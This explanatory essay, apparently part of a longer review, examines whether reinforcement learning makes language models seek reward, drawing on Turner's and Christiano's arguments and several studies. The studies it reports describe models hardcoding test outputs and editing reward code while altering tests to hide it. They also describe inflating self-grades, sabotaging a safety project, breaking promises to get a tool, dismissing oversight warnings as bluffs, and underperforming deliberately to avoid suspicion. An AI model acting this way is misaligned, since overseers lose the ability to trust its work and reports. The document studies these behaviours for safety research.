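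The model partly supports both Christiano and Turner. Selection favours behaviour that exploits the grader's mistakes, as Christiano argues. But a kludge can exploit them just as well as a reward-seeker can, so selection on behaviour doesn't determine the motive. Mallen says the motive then depends on what he calls implicit priors, which are the other factors that make training more likely to arrive at one pattern than another.

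He suggests two such priors in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, from January 2026. A single goal that applies everywhere may have an advantage because it is reinforced on every task, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges. A schemer also needs the extra reasoning that it should stop seeking fitness if this no longer serves its real goal. That reasoning may weaken if training never exercises it, which favours fitness-seekers over schemers.

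A commenter doubted the first of these, arguing that wanting to do well on evaluations is a very small part of what an agent needs to do well on them. If an agent that wants reward must still learn nearly everything a kludge must learn, the general goal saves little learning, and training would not strongly favor it. This seems right for a task like Sokoban, where the hard part is moving the boxes. The general goal saves more learning where the hard part is guessing what an unfamiliar grader will accept.

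Even if selection favours fitness-seekers, they don't have to seek reward. Mallen thinks reward isn't special among the goals close to selection. An agent might instead care about the return credited to its current action, which is what a basic policy-gradient update uses. When the only reward comes at the end of an answer, as is usual for language models, this produces the same behaviour as caring about the reward for the whole answer. Or an agent might want to influence deployment and be willing to give up reward for it. Suppose a company discards every model it catches tampering with its score. A model that wants reward may tamper and be discarded, while one that wants to be deployed leaves the score alone and is kept. "Selection" here includes the choices of the company's staff, who can favour a motive that the training algorithm alone would not.

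A successor post, *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, further divides reward-seekers into those that want reward only in the current episode and those that want it for a larger self, such as every model with the same parameters. The second kind has reasons to plan beyond its own episode, so asking how its motives arise is very similar to asking whether to expect schemers.

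Mallen also says that his model leaves out reflection and culture. An AI's reflection on its own motives could shape what it wants, and he thinks this could turn out to be the dominant cause of its motives. Much of what people want comes from culture rather than from selection in the ancestral environment, and he expects something similar of AIs once they can remember, communicate and learn during deployment. Selection by reward might then explain a model's motives at release better than its motives a year later.

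### General and local skill

The idea that a general goal gains from being useful everywhere is vague about how much it gains. In March 2026 *Physics of RL* turned it into a small mathematical model. It sorts a model's attempts at a task into those that reason about reward and those that don't. If $p$ is the share that do, $r$ their average reward and $\ell$ the average reward of the rest, the expected reward is

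$$J = p\,r + (1-p)\,\ell.$$

The post calls $\ell$ the local skill because it reflects methods that work on this task but may be useless on another. Each of the three quantities is the sigmoid $\sigma$ of an underlying parameter, as in the two-armed policy. The slope of $J$ is $p(1-p)(r-\ell)$ with respect to $p$'s parameter and $(1-p)\,\ell(1-\ell)$ with respect to $\ell$'s. The first slope is positive only while reasoning about reward has an advantage ($r > \ell$). The second describes how quickly the ordinary methods catch up.

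On a single task, reward-seeking can fail to spread because it is rare, even if it earns more on average. Suppose that 1 percent of attempts involve reasoning about reward, and that these earn 0.8 on average while the others earn 0.5. The slope for reward-seeking is about 0.003 and the slope for local skill is about 0.25, some 80 times steeper. If both are equally easy to learn, the ordinary methods will probably earn as much long before reasoning about reward becomes common, and training then stops favouring it.

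Now suppose there are 100 such tasks, and that reasoning about reward transfers fully between them while local skills don't transfer at all. Every task strengthens the same tendency to reason about reward, so its slope rises to about 0.3, while the slope for each local skill stays at 0.25. With 1,000 tasks, reward-seeking initially grows more than ten times as fast as each local skill. *Physics of RL* finds the same pattern in simulations with 1 to 10,000 environments. The rarer the reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it dominates.

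Turner raised this possibility in 2022, writing that with a broad curriculum, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, many tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward while each task reinforced its own methods only narrowly. He added that such a curriculum selects just as strongly for agents that do the rewarded activities. The toy model suggests that this reply works if the methods for different activities have enough in common to spread as well as thoughts about reward do. A commenter on *Physics of RL* made the related point that arithmetic presumably transfers well too and has nothing to do with seeking reward. A varied curriculum may favour general competence more than any particular motive.

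In this model, pretraining sets the starting value of $p$. A robot with no concept of reward starts at zero, where the slope is also zero, so $p$ stays there however many tasks there are. A language model starts above zero. The robot case summarizes the argument that Turner dropped, and the language model case summarizes his reason for dropping it.

Nobody has yet measured the model's quantities in a large training run. The model's author calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including the division of attempts into just two kinds, and proposes building small language models in which researchers could measure or set the starting share, the advantage and the transfer. The author also grants that a policy can score highly without representing reward. In the extreme case, it could memorize a good action for every training situation.

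The model's definition of a reward-seeker is also broader than Turner's. It covers any model that habitually reasons about wanting reward and acts on that reasoning, whether it wants reward for its own sake or as a means. If reasoning about reward spread in a varied training run, that would support Christiano's prediction, but Turner's first claim could still be true if the models wanted reward as a means to something else.

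## What tests on language models show about reward as a goal

A coding model that should write a function sometimes hardcodes the outputs expected by the unit tests, which are short programs that run the code and check its results. This is called reward hacking, and Gwern cited it in an argument with a reader who had relied on Turner's thesis. He wrote that people and language models do optimize reward, and that this is why Claude, Anthropic's AI model, hacks its rewards. Another commenter asked him for a theorem or a paper, since the claim was "at least a little bit important".

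### The quarrel over "reward hacking"

Turner answered this kind of argument in his December 2025 follow-up. He traces the confusion to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others, whose definition of "reward hacking" covers both reward optimization and specification gaming. In reward optimization, an AI tries to raise the numerical signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting its reward function to always return a huge number. Specification gaming includes hardcoding. Turner says that what people have observed is "basically pure specification gaming", which his essay was not about. Turner had confused the two himself. He drafted a post conceding that some of his predictions had failed, then remembered what he had predicted.

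Nobody disputes that hardcoding shows training selects for whatever passes the tests. Gwern also has to infer the motive from the behaviour, but in Mallen's behavioral selection model a fitness-seeker, a schemer and a kludge all hardcode. Turner's label doesn't settle the motive either, because it identifies only where in the chain from task to parameter update the model interfered. A model could hardcode outputs because it is pursuing the highest score and has found no other way to get it. Turner more or less grants this. He counts choosing actions because they maximize reward as reward optimization, even without tampering, and says there is no experimental data on it.

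Some readers accepted the distinction but doubted that it mattered. One described o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, as wanting to "solve the task", sometimes in strange ways that training had never explicitly rewarded. This reader didn't expect o3 to short-circuit its own reward if it could. But what o3 treats as the task is closer to what earns reward than to what people intend, since tampering with the testing code can count as solving it. The reader argued that if this trend continues, reinforcement learning may become unsafe for much the same reasons as if it produced pure reward optimizers.

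Another reader often says that an AI wants reward to mean that it does whatever would make the *untampered* reward function return a higher value. The function planner at the door to the reward register behaved this way when it took the coins, so this usage doesn't contradict Turner's first claim. The same reader thought nobody really expects an AI to care about the literal signal. Someone replied that it seemed quite plausible an AI would, since many people would try wireheading if it worked reliably.

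Engineers should also respond differently to the two goals. Better tests would help with a model that wants to pass tests, but a model that wants the stored reward number would still have as much reason to go after it, so engineers would have to protect the machinery that records it. The reader who talks loosely of wanting reward objected that a released model has no reward signal to overwrite, but conceded that this may change if models keep learning after release.

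### Opportunities to tamper

Turner's evidence about the reward signal itself comes from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 study by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, from flattery to false entries in a checklist of its own work. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that computed its reward, which they had never trained it to do. Turner reports 8 edits in 33,000 trials, but the study counted 45 in 32,768. Turner's figure is close to the number of trials, 7, in which the model also altered tests to hide the edit.

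The correction raises the rate from about 0.02 to 0.14 percent, which is still very low for a model that had already learned to cheat. If the model had mainly wanted a high number, and had understood that it could write one itself, it should have done so far more often. But it may not have understood this, or it may have been wary of an edit that looked forbidden. The result is evidence against a strong and general desire for the reward signal in that model, but it provides little evidence about models trained with much more reinforcement learning.

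*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) tests models that grade their own responses from 0 to 1 and receive the grade as reward. If an honest grade would be 0.6, writing 1 earns 0.4 more for the same response, so training favours inflated grades, and the experiments did produce them. This shows selection for the reward signal, but it doesn't test Turner's choice between reward and the task, because a model can write a good response and still grade it 1. A habit of writing 1 would be enough to produce the inflation, much like the trash robot's reflex for pressing a red button.

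In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They taught a model about several hacks through documents, then trained it on coding tasks where those hacks worked, taken from Anthropic's real training. One hack made the test program quit early with the exit code that signals success. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. When it worked on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the project 12 percent of the time.

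MacDiarmid and colleagues then repeated the training, but told the model in the prompt that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated, but showed much less of the other misbehaviour. The reward function was the same in both runs, so it alone can't have determined the goals the model learned. This fits Turner's description of reward as something that shapes a network, and is harder to reconcile with the view that a network simply absorbs its reward function as a goal.

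### What models write about their graders

Before answering, reasoning models write out a chain of thought, which researchers can search for stated motives. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that models in training wrote openly about their plans to cheat on tests. The researchers also used a monitor to detect remarks about the training process, such as mentions of reward functions. It flagged only a few hundred samples over the whole training run, mostly by mistake. In two samples that the researchers published, the model guessed that something odd about the task might be there because it was in training.

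Turner commented that the model was optimizing for passing the tests but did not state that it wanted to pass them to make the reward signal high. He also disliked the researchers' comparison with Hanoi in 1902, where the government paid for rat tails and people began to farm rats. The farmers already wanted money, whereas a model doesn't start out wanting reward.

Models have since written the kind of text that Turner found missing. In March 2026, OpenAI published *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, in which Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya study part of o3's training, before any safety training. They define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the task describes. In one transcript, a late checkpoint writes about which answers will "maximize final reward" and states that it cares only about its grade for this conversation.

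Such reasoning became more common as training went on. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. Metagaming in the broader sense also rose in tests of engineering skill. In at least one test, metagaming rose while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase there. The model also searched more often for a grader in its environment. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out about a task's hidden tests.

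Turner gives four ways to read a sentence such as "To get higher reward, I should do X":

- The model may use "reward" loosely for doing well.
- It may be repeating a pattern from its pretraining text, in which AIs reason about reward.
- It may want reward as a means to some other goal.
- It may value reward for its own sake, which is what his first claim denies.

The o3 transcripts give some support to the first reading. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that the model used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, and that it came to use "watchers" and "scoreboard" for overseers. It also wrote "Redwood" (from Redwood Research) for nearly anything to do with evaluation or deception. This doesn't rule out the other readings, because a model can use words loosely and still pursue what they roughly refer to.

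The discussion of *A Toy Environment for Exploring Reasoning About Reward* raised the question of whether reward is a means or an end. In this test, a user asks for an odd or even number, but a stray block in the prompt contains a hint that a grader rewards the opposite. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early one or the released o3, whatever name the experimenters gave the reward field. It sometimes did so even when told in the prompt that this would be misaligned. When warned in the prompt that people would review its reasoning, it sometimes concluded that the warning was a bluff.

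One commenter concluded that the model must be close to wanting reward in the current episode, because a schemer would not reveal itself for so little gain. The post's author replied that nobody can tell, because a model that first sought reward to protect a long-term goal might have practised this so much that it no longer thinks about the goal. The model had also had no safety training, so it had little reason to expect cheating to have bad consequences for it. This is the same difficulty Ngo raised about terminal and instrumental values, and reading more of the transcripts doesn't seem to resolve it.

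Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview describes a similar puzzle. The model gained access to the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An agent that wanted only the highest score would have done this only if it feared losing that score. Avoiding detection could also serve many goals unrelated to reward.

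Researchers can at least distinguish a model mentioning a grader from a model acting for the grader's sake. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) gives models requests from a user who claims to be one of their graders. A second model reads the reasoning and records separately whether it mentions the grader, gives the grader as a reason to comply, or expresses suspicion of a test. Separating these removes some false positives, but a model's stated reason might not be what produced its answer.

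A model can also respond to a grader without writing about it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports signs of grader awareness in the network's activations in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the reasoning mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of this awareness. The model then earned less reward in some training environments and showed fewer of the habits that graders encourage, according to the results quoted in a comment on the forum version of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The representation therefore affects behaviour, but the changes were mostly in style and presentation, and Anthropic thought the awareness usually reflected a passive belief that somebody would grade the work.

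### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If a model's stated reasons are unreliable, experimenters can change what it believes will earn reward and watch what it does. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research do this by training the model on thousands of invented documents in which the new belief is true. One is the transcript of a company meeting at which OpenAI's leadership calls double quotation marks in code "a commitment". The researchers avoid putting the belief in the prompt, where a model might take it for a trick.

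The documents describe what graders and other people prefer, but not how AIs behave, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. They also set the grader against somebody else. In early trials, a model that learned that one party preferred a certain style often inferred that other parties must like it too. Højmark and colleagues therefore train two copies of each model. In one, the grader prefers a certain feature, such as double quotes, and another authority prefers its opposite. In the other copy, the preferences are reversed. If the feature appears in a share $p$ of the first copy's answers and a share $q$ of the second copy's, the measure is the difference between the logarithms of the odds:

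$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

Tests on four checkpoints of the o3 run covered three aspects of coding style on 14 sets of tasks. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew over training against all three, while the gaps between the other authorities changed much less. A general increase in obedience to the documents should have widened all the gaps. The growth was clear on short programming tasks and on tasks that involve a promise, but smaller and less certain on ethical dilemmas and on a set of standard programming exercises.

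A further experiment studied honesty using the tasks that involve a promise. The model needs a restricted tool to finish a coding task, and can get access only by promising a supervisor that it won't use the tool. In one copy, the grader wants the task done at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, their preferences are swapped. The late checkpoint broke its promise in 87 percent of runs when it believed the grader wanted the task done, and in 9 percent when it believed the grader wanted honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. On the same measure as before, the late checkpoint scores 4.2 and the early one 0.7.

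The 87 percent was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had seen any of the documents, so learning that graders reward dishonesty didn't cause it to break promises. It already did, and it stopped when it came to believe that the grader wanted them kept. This is the strongest evidence so far that ordinary training can make a model's choices depend on what it thinks a grader rewards. The experiment resembles the devaluation test on mice, except that it gave the model a false belief instead of feeding an animal until it was full.

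Højmark and colleagues checked the method on separate models they had trained to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. On short tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On the other three sets of tasks, however, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained with reinforcement learning until the models edited their unit-test files instead of solving the problems. For one choice of style on short tasks, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one of these models, and from 2 to 15 in the other. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so at least the first model had learned something more general than editing tests.

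The evidence of growth comes from only one training run, and training on the documents may change a model in ways the researchers didn't intend. In their reasoning, the o3 checkpoints also almost never mentioned anyone's preferences except the grader's, so part of the gap may reflect which preferences that reasoning included. Højmark and colleagues examined several such explanations, and none adequately accounted for the growth.

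Their definition of reward-seeking is broader than Turner's. It covers any model that represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards, whether the model wants approval as an end or as a means. The grader can be a monitor that a released model thinks is watching. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, describes Anthropic's findings on grader awareness as consistent with the trend they found, but not as direct measurements of reward-seeking. Their experiments directly measure loyalty to the grader's preferences, but don't show whether a model would bypass the grader to change the reward number.

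### Turner's two predictions

Turner's December 2025 predictions set a higher bar. His first is that nobody will publish a credible result in which a system meets all of these conditions:

- It chooses more reward without the finished task over the finished task without more reward in more than 70 percent of cases, across diverse tasks.
- The behaviour came from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward or training on examples of doing so.
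- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by changing stored values or deceiving the process that assigns reward.

The second prediction, about the cause, fails only if the first fails and researchers also show that the behaviour doesn't come from stories about AIs. They could repeat the result with a model that had never read about AI, reliably remove the stereotype of the badly behaved AI, or trace the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone.

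The table compares the nearest candidates with the first prediction.

| Result | Reward over the task in more than 70 percent of cases? | From standard training? | Aimed at the signal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* | No, it tampered in about 0.1 percent of trials | No, the tasks invited gaming by design | Yes, when it tampered |
| *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* | Not tested | Doubtful, since models rarely set their own reward | Arguably |
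| Late o3 checkpoint | Perhaps, in one test | Yes, apart from the added beliefs | No |
| Redwood's test-editing models | Not tested | Probably | Borderline |

The "perhaps" for o3 comes from the promise experiment. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader wanted honesty, it kept its promise in 91 percent of runs, even though this meant leaving the coding task unfinished. It seems to have chosen reward over the task. But the early checkpoint also kept its promise in 76 percent of runs under the same belief, and both may have done so partly because the documents primed them to think about honesty. The experiment also covered only one kind of scenario, and the model did not alter the reward signal.

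Redwood's models come closest to meeting the last condition. Their unit tests determine the reward, so editing the test files changes how reward is assigned, while hardcoding the expected outputs does not. Turner might still call editing the tests an unintended way to complete the task. Nobody in these experiments offered the models a finished solution that would earn no reward, so the first condition remains untested. None of the results meets all three conditions, so the second prediction also stands.

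That supports Turner's first claim less than it may seem to. A model could care about reward above everything else and never meet the last condition, because its engineers kept the signal out of reach or because it could see that tampering would fail. The late o3 checkpoint might be such a model, or it might only want its grader's approval.

### What a decisive experiment would vary

A better experiment would offer the missing choice between doing the task and receiving reward. For example, a coding model could either fix a bug while the scoring program is disconnected, or leave the bug and write a passing score into the file that the learning algorithm reads. Experimenters would repeat the choice with many kinds of task and different amounts at stake, and include other ways to break the link between the work and the score, such as editing the tests.

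The experimenters would then devalue reward by varying what the model believes the score is for. In one condition, it believes the score affects training and decides which model the company releases. In the other, it believes the company will never update or use it again and that nobody cares about the score file. If the model writes the passing score in 80 percent of runs in the first condition and 10 percent in the second, it mostly pursued reward as a means to something else. If the rate stays at 80 percent, the experimenters could check for a habit by moving the score file so that the practised commands no longer work.

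The experimenters would need checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning to know whether that training produced the preference. They would also need a second model, trained without stories about AI, to know whether such stories produced it. That model would be expensive to train and might not understand the choice.

Making a model believe all this would be difficult. When Højmark and colleagues simply stated the grader's preferences in the prompt, GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, sided with the grader under one version of the prompt and slightly against it under another that differed by one line. In some transcripts it treated the conflict as a trap. An o3 checkpoint argued that it should side with users because the graders would reward that, so a reward-seeking model could have looked like one that was not seeking reward. Training on documents avoids these problems for now, but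 the researchers doubt that it will keep working on models that can recognize an implanted belief.
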